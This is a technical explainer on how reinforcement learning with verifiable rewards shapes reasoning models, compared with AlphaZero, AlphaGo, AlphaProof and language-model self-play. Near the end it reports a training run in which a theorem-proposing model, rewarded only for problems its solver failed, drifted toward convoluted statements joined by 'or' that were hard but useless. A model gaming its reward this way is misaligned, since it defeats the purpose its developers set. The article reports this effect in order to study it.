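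Power sampling differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start with word A, which leads to a single solution with 40% probability, or word B, which leads to three solutions with 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the words, 40% and 60%, gives A a 31% chance. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of $3 \times 0.04 = 0.12$, so A has a 57% chance. Power sampling favours a word that leads to one very probable solution, while a low temperature favours a word with many less probable continuations.

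Nobody can compute $p(x)^\alpha$ for every possible chain, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling when only relative probabilities are available. The software picks a random point in the current chain $x$ and has the model rewrite everything after it, which gives a new chain $x'$. It accepts the new chain with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right),$$

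where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$. Karan and Du built up each solution in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten such steps per block. For a typical MATH-500 solution, this meant generating about nine times as many tokens as usual.

| Model, MATH-500 scores | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
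| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on the Qwen models without any training. It did better on a programming test, but the GRPO models had been trained only on mathematics. Its advantage over GRPO on Microsoft's Phi model is weaker evidence, because that GRPO run barely improved the model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Lowering the temperature alone produced 63% to 77% of power sampling's improvement on MATH-500, so most of that improvement came from avoiding unlikely tokens.

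Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500, power sampling added only 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of what reinforcement learning added. On the AIME, it did not consistently improve scores. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed at 10.0% on the 2022–2024 problems. It rose from 9.6% to 13.8% on the 2025 problems, but always taking the most probable token did about as well. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 20.0% to 16.7% on the 2024 problems.

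Like a low temperature, power sampling helps only when the base model's more probable solutions are correct. With $\alpha = 4$ and only two possible solutions, the correct one's probability rises to 84% if it starts at 60%, but falls to about 0.02% if it starts at 10%. Qwen3-4B-Base gets 71% of its MATH-500 answers right but only 10% of its AIME answers, so sharpening is much more likely to strengthen a mistake on the AIME. For example, the base model's most common answer to the problem about pairs of whole numbers was 168, which is wrong.

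Even on MATH-500, power sampling mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Given eight attempts per problem, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling.

Long solutions also caused problems for the sampler. On the AIME, the share of solutions with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Power sampling favors high-probability text, and repetitive text has a high probability because it is easy to predict. Ten steps per block may also be too few for such long solutions, so a better sampler might get better results. The AIME results are evidence against the claim that current sharpening methods explain the effect of training, but they don't rule out every form of sharpening.

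### Formats first, reasoning later

Some of the improvement comes from writing answers in a form the verifier can read. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise. They trained one autoencoder on activity from 13 stages of a GRPO run, so that each feature had the same meaning throughout.

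The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

Du and colleagues scored each solution in two ways to separate format from mathematics. Strict scoring followed the same rule as the reward and required a correct answer inside the right markers, while lenient scoring accepted a correct answer in any form.

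| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Answers with the right markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After 600 steps of GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Untrained, with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Training more than tripled the strict score, but the lenient score rose by only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. Adding the strengthened features directly to the untrained model had the same effect as training. According to the abstract, this recovered about 80% of the improvement, but in the strict scores it recovered the full improvement.

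Longer training also improved the model's mathematics, not just how it presented its answers. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the lenient score reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model in that test. Removing a separate group of features linked to arithmetic lowered the trained model's lenient score on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features hardly changed it. But adding the arithmetic features to the untrained model recovered only a small part of the improvement, so better calculation seems to depend on more than strengthening a few features.

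Du and colleagues also looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model had failed them when it always chose the most probable token, but it solved each one at least once in 64 sampled attempts. That isn't surprising, since its average success rate on them was 23.5%. The result shows that training made the model more reliable on easy problems, but it is weak evidence about problems as hard as those in the AIME.

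Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect to early training. They raised an untrained model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the improvement from training, which raised it to 61.4%.

Formatting can't explain most of the AIME improvement in Zhang and colleagues' experiment either. About 12% of the base model's AIME solutions had no final answer. If those had been right as often as the rest, its score would have risen by about 1.4 points, whereas training raised it by 9.3.

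### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

A model's score can improve even when the reward does not depend on correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave rewards at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. In the first version of the paper, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 points from rewarding only the format.

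A random reward shouldn't push the model in any direction on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement to GRPO's clipping, which can strengthen behaviour that is already common. For a token with a probability of 0.9, as in the ByteDance team's example, clipping never stops updates that raise the probability, but it stops updates that lower it once it falls below 0.72. Random rewards can therefore favour tokens that were already likely.

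Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote code as part of its reasoning. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of solutions with code rose from about 65% to more than 90% with spurious rewards, and accuracy rose too. The same process would not help a model whose common habits are less useful. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports in a review of the debate that Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with random rewards.

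Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the correct answer to 53.6% without seeing the full question. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any.

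Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, rewarding answers at random made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They concluded that contamination explains the earlier gains. The contamination is hard to dispute, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that it caused the gains. Long calculations leave little room to choose a better approach, so random rewards might fail there even if they had improved the model's approach to MATH problems.

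Wu and colleagues also found that much of Qwen's apparent gain disappeared when they tested the original model without its chat format and always took the most probable token. Some of the improvement from random rewards may therefore come from the model adapting to the prompt format.

Contamination could also explain part of Karan and Du's result, because a memorised solution has a high probability and power sampling would therefore tend to produce it. It is unlikely to explain all of the result, since Zhang and colleagues saw a similar small improvement on MATH-500 with a Llama model.

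Later work suggests that random rewards can help models other than Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised an OLMo 2 model from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though random tokens replaced the training problems. The improvement depended on keeping an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The instruction also told the model how to write its final answer, so part of the gain could again come from learning the format.

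*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A higher score on an old test doesn't show that a model learned from correct answers unless the researchers also try random rewards or use problems newer than the model.

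Zhang and colleagues did not test random rewards, but with correct rewards, their Qwen3-4B-Base model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 9.8% to 22.9%. In another experiment, the gains that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made with random rewards largely vanished on the same problems. The comparison is indirect because the models differ, but it makes it less likely that Qwen3-4B-Base improved only through formatting, memorised answers or habits that any reward would have strengthened.

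## How does AlphaZero learn, and how much of it do reasoning models share?

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It began with random parameters and the rules of each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

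AlphaZero, like a reasoning model trained with RLVR, learns from its own attempts and an automatic score. But its training also includes a search that finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and standard RLVR has no such step.

### One network and a search

AlphaZero has a single neural network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$. For a board position $s$, it computes

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

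The vector $\mathbf{p}$ contains a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$. The number $v$ is the predicted result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win).

The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. Before each training move, it runs 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. A simulation starts at the current position and works down a tree of positions that earlier simulations have built. In each position it takes the move with the highest value of

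$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

AlphaZero took this rule from AlphaGo Zero, a slightly older program that played only Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes that program in detail. $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have taken move $a$ from position $s$, and the sum adds up the visits to every move $b$ from that position. $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions those simulations reached, and is zero for an untried move. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gives the move, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. The second term favours moves that the network rates as probable and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as visits to the move accumulate.

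When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The software stores the new move probabilities and adds $v$ to the average of every move on the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent. After the last simulation, the search gives each move a probability

$$\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. In AlphaZero's training games, the probability is simply the move's share of the visits.

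The example of the three methods shows how much a search can change. Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 70%, B 25% and C 5%. Evaluations average −0.2 after A, +0.2 after B and +0.9 after C, which match winning rates of 40%, 60% and 95% if there are no draws. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$, and the same evaluation every time a move is tried, the first 28 simulations go to A and B. C's bonus grows with the total number of visits until the 29th simulation goes to C. Because C's average is high, almost all the later simulations go there too, and after 800 simulations C has about 95% of the visits.

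Real evaluations are noisier because the network may misjudge a position. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging many evaluations lets the errors cancel out. The older method in chess programs looks for the best line against the best replies, so one large error can decide the move. AlphaZero also adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so the search may try even a move to which the network gives a very low probability.

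### Training on what the search found

AlphaZero plays both sides of a game this way, with a new search for every move. The rules then determine the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1 for each player. For every position in the game, training reduces the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term moves the predicted result towards the actual one. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities and the network's, and it is smallest when the two agree. The third, weighted by the constant $c$, discourages large parameters. The improved network guides the search in later games.

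The second term has the same form as the loss in imitation training. AlphaZero's network learns its moves by imitating its own choices after a search of 800 simulations, rather than a person's choices. The reward affects the moves only indirectly. It trains the network to evaluate positions, and those evaluations guide the search.

This makes the update very different from a policy gradient. If the network stores a score for each move, the update changes each score in proportion to the search's probability for that move minus the network's. In the example, that difference is +0.90 for C and about −0.22 for B. Starting from the same shares, the policy gradient gave +0.024 for C and +0.031 for B, so at first it raised the score of B, the second-best option, more than that of C. The learning rate scales these changes but doesn't affect their order.

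Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger in practice. Its Elo rating was 3,055 when the network played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. If the scale holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because it takes one way of choosing moves and returns a better one.

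GRPO has no such operator, because it only reweights chains the model has already written. Voting over 16 attempts improves on a single attempt, but DeepSeek used it only to test R1-Zero.

A chain of thought can contain a search, since the model may try an approach, check it and abandon it. DeepSeek describes its training as encouraging such search. GRPO reinforces the whole chain, including the abandoned attempts. AlphaZero instead trains its network to reach the search's conclusion immediately, so the next search starts with a stronger network. A language model would come closer to this if it learned to directly give an answer that had previously taken thousands of tokens, and then used the saved tokens on harder problems.

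| | AlphaZero | Standard RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters and the rules | A model pretrained on mostly human text |
| Source of data | Games against itself | The model's own chains for problems from a fixed set |
| Reward | Win, draw or loss under exact rules | A correct final answer or passed tests |
| Credit | A separate target for every move and position | With GRPO, the same advantage for every token in a chain |
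| Search | 800 simulations before each training move | None, apart from any searching within the chain |
| Source of difficulty | An opponent that improves with the player | The problems developers choose |
| Possible ceiling | Perfect play, or the limits of the network and search | Problems the model never solves, and tasks without a reliable check |

AlphaZero could start from random play because its opponent was always at its own level. A game of Go between two random players still has a winner, so AlphaZero could learn from the moves that led to the win. As the player improves, the opponent does too, so the results stay informative. RLVR, by contrast, needs a pretrained model, because a model that wrote random tokens would almost never earn a reward. It is a separate question whether a reasoning model can keep up the supply of suitable problems by writing them itself.

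### AlphaGo began with human games

The training of reasoning models has more in common with AlphaGo, the program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly on positions it hadn't seen. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with the update

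$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t.$$

Here $\rho$ stands for the network's parameters, $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability of the move $a_t$ that the network played in position $s_t$, and $z_t$ for the final result, +1 or −1. This is the policy gradient with an outcome reward. Every move in a won game, even a bad one, gets the same credit, just as every token does in a chain of thought that reaches the correct answer.

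The reinforcement learning network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. So a system that starts with human examples and then learns from results can improve a great deal even if its training doesn't use AlphaZero's search.

But when AlphaGo's designers added a tree search for play, the imitation network suggested moves better than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The search could use that variety because it had another way to decide which move was best. Base language models have a similar advantage when they overtake their trained versions at large $k$, where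 many attempts are allowed.

The parallel with AlphaGo has limits. AlphaGo's opponents became stronger during training, while RLVR problems don't change. AlphaGo also trained a value network to evaluate positions and used it to search during play. RLVR most resembles AlphaGo's second training stage, which came before the value network and the search.

R1-Zero started from a pretrained base model, and so from far more human data than AlphaGo did. This makes it less like AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, than its name suggests.

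To compare learning from people with learning from self-play, DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves. It predicted 60.4% of them correctly, a record at the time, and at first played better than the self-taught network. The self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours of training, although it remained worse at predicting human moves.

Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, but in a different order. Beginners learn early about ladders, sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. It also found corner sequences that professionals play, and later played new variations more often than those.

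AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind program, used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. This suggests that human data wasn't necessary for the strongest play. It is weaker evidence that starting from human data weakened play, because AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed features and an older way of evaluating positions.

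### Searching through text

DeepSeek tried AlphaZero's approach while developing R1. It prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, so that a tree search could branch from one step to the next. A pretrained value model guided the search towards answers. DeepSeek then trained both models on the questions and the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why this didn't scale. The first is that the space of possible texts is exponentially larger than the space of chess games. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, but the model could then get stuck on solutions that were better only than their close alternatives. The second is that the value model guides every step of the search, and it is hard to train one that can judge individual steps. DeepSeek found that search can still improve answers when a model is in use,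 and says that its failure doesn't rule the method out.

The first difficulty depends on what the search treats as a choice. Chess offers about 35 moves per position and lasts about 80 moves, which gives roughly $10^{124}$ possible games, compared with about $10^{360}$ for Go. A chain of 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives $10^{50{,}000}$ possible texts, but nearly all of them are nonsense to which a language model gives almost no probability. If only one token in 25 offered a real choice, and only between two options, there would be $2^{400}$ texts, or about $10^{120}$, which is close to the figure for chess. A search that branched only at those points would be much more manageable, though it would first have to find them.

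The second difficulty seems more serious. A chess position contains almost everything needed to judge what can happen next, and a player can't take back a blunder. A model that drops the factor of 4 in the AIME problem may still notice the mistake and correct it, so the value of an unfinished chain depends on how likely the model is to fix its mistakes. DeepSeek makes this point about long chains in general.

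An experiment with PPO supports this. On MATH problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO when PPO's $\lambda$ was set to the usual 0.95, but nearly matched it when $\lambda$ was 1. PPO relies less on the value model's predictions when $\lambda = 1$, so the improvement suggests that those predictions were a weak point.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, avoid a trained value model. They build a tree of reasoning steps during RLVR, check the final answers with a verifier, and pass the results back to the steps that led there. If step $i$ lies on a path of $l$ steps, its score changes by the result, +1 or −1, multiplied by

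$$\max(i/l,\ 0.1).$$

In a successful ten-step solution, the last step therefore gets 1, the fifth gets 0.5 and the first gets 0.1. Extra rules prevent failures from cancelling the credit of steps that have already led to a correct answer.

To decide where to continue, the software compares all the unfinished ends of the tree using

$$F(s) = \lambda_1 \tanh\big(Q_{\text{parent}}(s)\big) + \lambda_2 H(s) + \lambda_3 \sqrt{d(s)/d_{\max}}.$$

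$Q_{\text{parent}}(s)$ is the average score of the preceding step, $H(s)$ is the model's uncertainty, $d(s)$ is the depth of the step, and $d_{\max}$ is the greatest depth allowed. The three $\lambda$ weights set how much each term counts. If the search finds no correct answer, the model learns from the wrong path it was most confident about, which worked better than choosing a random wrong path.

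Searching on every problem would take too much compute, so Wu and colleagues first give the model four ordinary attempts at each one. They typically search only if fewer than 25% succeed, meaning all four fail, because the model usually learns nothing from such problems under GRPO. The software also stores correct solutions found by the search and reuses them while the model still struggles with the problem.

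The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests. Wu and colleagues report that it beat models trained for longer with ordinary RLVR, while using 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours. Search during training can evidently help a small model, which weakens DeepSeek's first objection. But the search started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and a result with a model this small doesn't show that the method would work at R1's scale.

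Credit assignment also remains crude. The formula gives the first steps the least credit, although in the AIME problem the first step, setting up the two equations, matters most. AlphaZero's search provides a considered alternative at every move, while DeepSearch mainly finds correct solutions that ordinary sampling would miss.

### AlphaProof and exact checking

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, is the closest equivalent of AlphaZero for mathematical reasoning. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. A Lean proof consists mostly of tactics, short commands that simplify a goal or split it into smaller ones. After each tactic, Lean shows exactly which goals remain, much as a chessboard shows the position after a move.

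In AlphaProof, a network proposes tactics and estimates how much of the proof is left. A tree search tries the proposals, and the network learns from the proofs the search finds. This largely avoids DeepSeek's second difficulty, because Lean rejects an invalid step at once instead of leaving the mistake in the text until the model notices it. The first difficulty remains because there is no fixed list of possible tactics, so AlphaProof considers only those its network suggests.

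AlphaProof relied on human work, however, and in this respect it is closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaZero. DeepMind pretrained the network on code and mathematics and fine-tuned it on proofs that people had written in Lean. The training problems also came largely from people, and a language model translated them into millions of formal statements.

For the hardest problems, it also trains while trying to solve them. It generates many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, learns from its attempts at those, and then returns to the original problem with the updated network. AlphaZero, by contrast, adapts to a position only through search, since its parameters stay fixed during a match.

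At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

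A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that wrote ordinary mathematical prose reached gold-medal scores within the contestants' time limit. Models can therefore write Olympiad proofs without an exact checker at every step. But neither company published enough to show how much search its model had used, so it's unclear whether search was necessary.

### The "era of experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, draw a much broader conclusion from these systems in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitation can bring AI to a competent human level in many areas but probably not beyond that level in every area, because the supply of good human text is running out and doesn't contain new theorems, technologies or scientific discoveries. They expect agents to learn mainly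 from the results of their own actions, which can supply new data as long as the agents keep acting.

Silver and Sutton also object to using human reasoning as a model for machines. A system that imitated the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain the physical world through spirits, and it could discover the error only by making predictions and observing the results. They want agents to learn over long periods from rewards based on measurable outcomes, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, or exam results for a language tutor. They cite AlphaProof as an early example because it generated far more proofs than the human ones it started from.

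The best objection comes from the conditions AlphaZero trained under. It had a perfect simulator, because the rules determine what follows each move, and the final score took no effort to obtain and was beyond dispute. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,400 every second. Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach applied most directly to games of perfect information in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A medical trial can take years, a company can't run the same decision a million times, and heart rate is only a partial measure of health. Search would also be much less useful in these settings, because an agent would have to predict the consequences of its actions with a model that might be wrong.

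Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn such models of the world, and they propose that users help choose and adjust the rewards. The plan is reasonable, but AlphaZero's results don't test either part of it. Neither do the successes of RLVR, because in mathematics and programming, as in AlphaZero's games, attempts take few resources and can be checked automatically.

Sutton has since become more critical of language models. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they lack a real goal in the world. He doubted they were a good starting point for learning from experience. Silver has left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn through reinforcement learning.

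Karpathy responded to Sutton's argument in an interview with Patel the following month. He said that animals don't start from nothing either, because evolution has built much of their ability into them, and he described pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. The results so far support Karpathy on the starting point, since every successful RLVR system compared above began with a pretrained model. They don't settle how much a model can improve through experience after pretraining. An agent that far surpassed its human data in a field with slow and noisy feedback, such as laboratory biology, would be much better evidence for Silver and Sutton's claim than another success in a game.

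## Can a reasoning model set its own problems, as AlphaZero supplies its own opponent?

AlphaZero never ran out of suitable games, because its opponent improved along with it and the rules determined the result of every game. A model trained on a fixed set of mathematics problems runs out of useful ones, because it learns nothing from problems it always solves. Somebody then has to write harder problems with known answers, and several groups have tried to get the model to do this itself.

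### A model that writes its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write and solve programming exercises. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As solver, the same model has to work out a missing part. Suppose the program adds up the squares of the numbers in a list, the input is [1, 2, 3] and the output is 14. The solver may have to predict the output, or find any input that gives 14, such as [3, 2, 1]. In the third type of exercise, the solver gets a short description and some example inputs and outputs and has to write a program, which the software tests on further examples.

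The interpreter also screens the exercises, so the model never judges its own work. A program must run without errors, avoid a list of risky packages and return the same output when run twice.

If the solver succeeds on a share $s$ of its attempts at an exercise, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

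Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but among exercises that earn anything, the hardest earn the most. One success in eight attempts earns 0.875, while four earn 0.5. Very hard exercises do badly only because the solver usually fails every attempt. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the solver makes $n$ attempts, the expected reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at 0.65, when $p$ is about 26%. For an exercise with a 1% chance of success, it is only 0.07.

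Training started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. These are the average scores on three programming tests and six mathematics tests:

| Starting model | Programming, before → after | Mathematics, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
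| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The programming exercises the model set itself raised its mathematics scores by 15 points, more than they raised its programming scores. Two models that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Coder model but learned from programming problems chosen by humans gained only about 4 points in mathematics. Some of the 15 points may reflect how easily Qwen's mathematics scores rise, since even random rewards can raise them, and Llama gained much less.

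The 7-billion-parameter Coder model averaged 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best rival of its size, which had learned from 57,000 curated problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen2.5 model. When Absolute Zero started from that model too, it averaged 46.8, so training on its own problems left it 1.8 points short of the rival trained on human ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the proposer's training contributed. When they trained only the solver and prompted the current model for exercises, the overall average fell by just 1.4 points. The proposer still improved without a reward of its own, because it shares its parameters with the solver. Leaving past exercises out of the proposer's prompt lowered the average by 3 points, and training only on predicting outputs lowered it by 3.5. In these runs, variety in the exercises mattered more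 than rewarding the proposer for their difficulty.

"Zero data" refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. The model had already been trained on a great deal of human-written code, and people chose the three types of exercise.

### Playing games against itself

A competitive game is closer to AlphaZero's set-up, because nobody has to write problems. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with only a jack, a queen and a king) and a simple negotiation over trades. One model plays both sides and reasons in text before each move, and its only reward is the game's final result.

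The software keeps a separate baseline for each game and each side. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then counts as +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second, so the update doesn't reward the model for moving first. When the researchers removed these baselines, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning.

They compared self-play with SFT on 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. These are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning:

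| Model | Before training | SFT on expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play had the best average for every model, although supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did better on two of the eight tests for Llama. SFT also achieved more than half of self-play's improvement in the two Qwen3 models, so they could have learned much of what they gained from the games by imitation.

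The largest gains, 8 to 10 points, were in base models, while the two models with earlier fine-tuning gained only 1.4 and 2 points. This suggests that self-play partly taught the base models what ordinary fine-tuning would have taught them. Mathematics problems also seem to teach more mathematics than self-play does. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 6.2% to 13.3% on the 2025 AIME, while Zhang and colleagues' RLVR run on mathematics problems raised the same model to 22.9%, though the two teams tested it differently.

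The researchers then replaced the model's copy of itself with other opponents. Training against random moves failed. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a Google model that stayed fixed, the win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but scores on the reasoning tests improved less than with self-play. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit one opponent's patterns of play. In self-play, the win rate against a copy from 16 training steps earlier stayed between 50% and 52%.

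An even record shows that the games remained balanced, but not that the model improved, because two equally weak players would also split their games. The model's results against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which it did not train against, are better evidence of progress. Its average win rate across six different games, three of them new to the model, rose from 18.7% to 59.5%. Alibaba's ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model won 57.6%.

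### What self-play changes in the model

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined the Absolute Zero method on Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. As in Yue and colleagues' study of RLVR, the base models overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts per problem. But their lead was not statistically significant, so self-play may preserve more of a model's range than ordinary RLVR.

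The exercises got harder during training. Chae and colleagues took 800 output-prediction exercises from different stages of training and gave them to the same models, which solved fewer of the later ones. Entropy fell during training, as it does in RLVR, but stayed higher when the model proposed exercises than when it solved them.

Self-play also falls between SFT and RLVR in how many parameters it changes. In the 7-billion-parameter models, SFT left 3% of the parameters unchanged, self-play left 46%, and RLVR left 94% in one model and 98% in another. Chae and colleagues took the SFT and RLVR models from public releases whose data and settings differed, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

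GRPO learns only from groups of answers that include both right and wrong ones. These groups are most common when the solver succeeds half the time, so a proposer ought to set problems of that difficulty. Chae and colleagues rewarded the proposer with $1 - 2|s - 0.5|$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate, and final accuracy fell by 2%. R-Zero, another 2025 system in which a model sets problems for a solver, had used a similar target successfully, so the exact target apparently matters less than the rest of the method.

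### Hard problems that teach nothing

If a model is rewarded for setting problems that a solver gets wrong, it can earn that reward with badly written problems as well as with difficult ones. Chess self-play doesn't have this flaw, because a player that is harder to beat is a better opponent.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw this happen in a long run on formal proofs. They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model DeepSeek had trained to write proofs in Lean, and 3,323 Lean theorems. For each theorem the solver hadn't proved, a proposer wrote a related but simpler one. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate, more than 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", and the statements became long and convoluted. These theorems were difficult but gave the solver little help with the original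 ones.

Bailey and colleagues' remedy was a third role, the Guide. The Guide is a copy of the starting model that scores each new theorem for its relevance to the unsolved one and for clarity. The proposer's reward is the product

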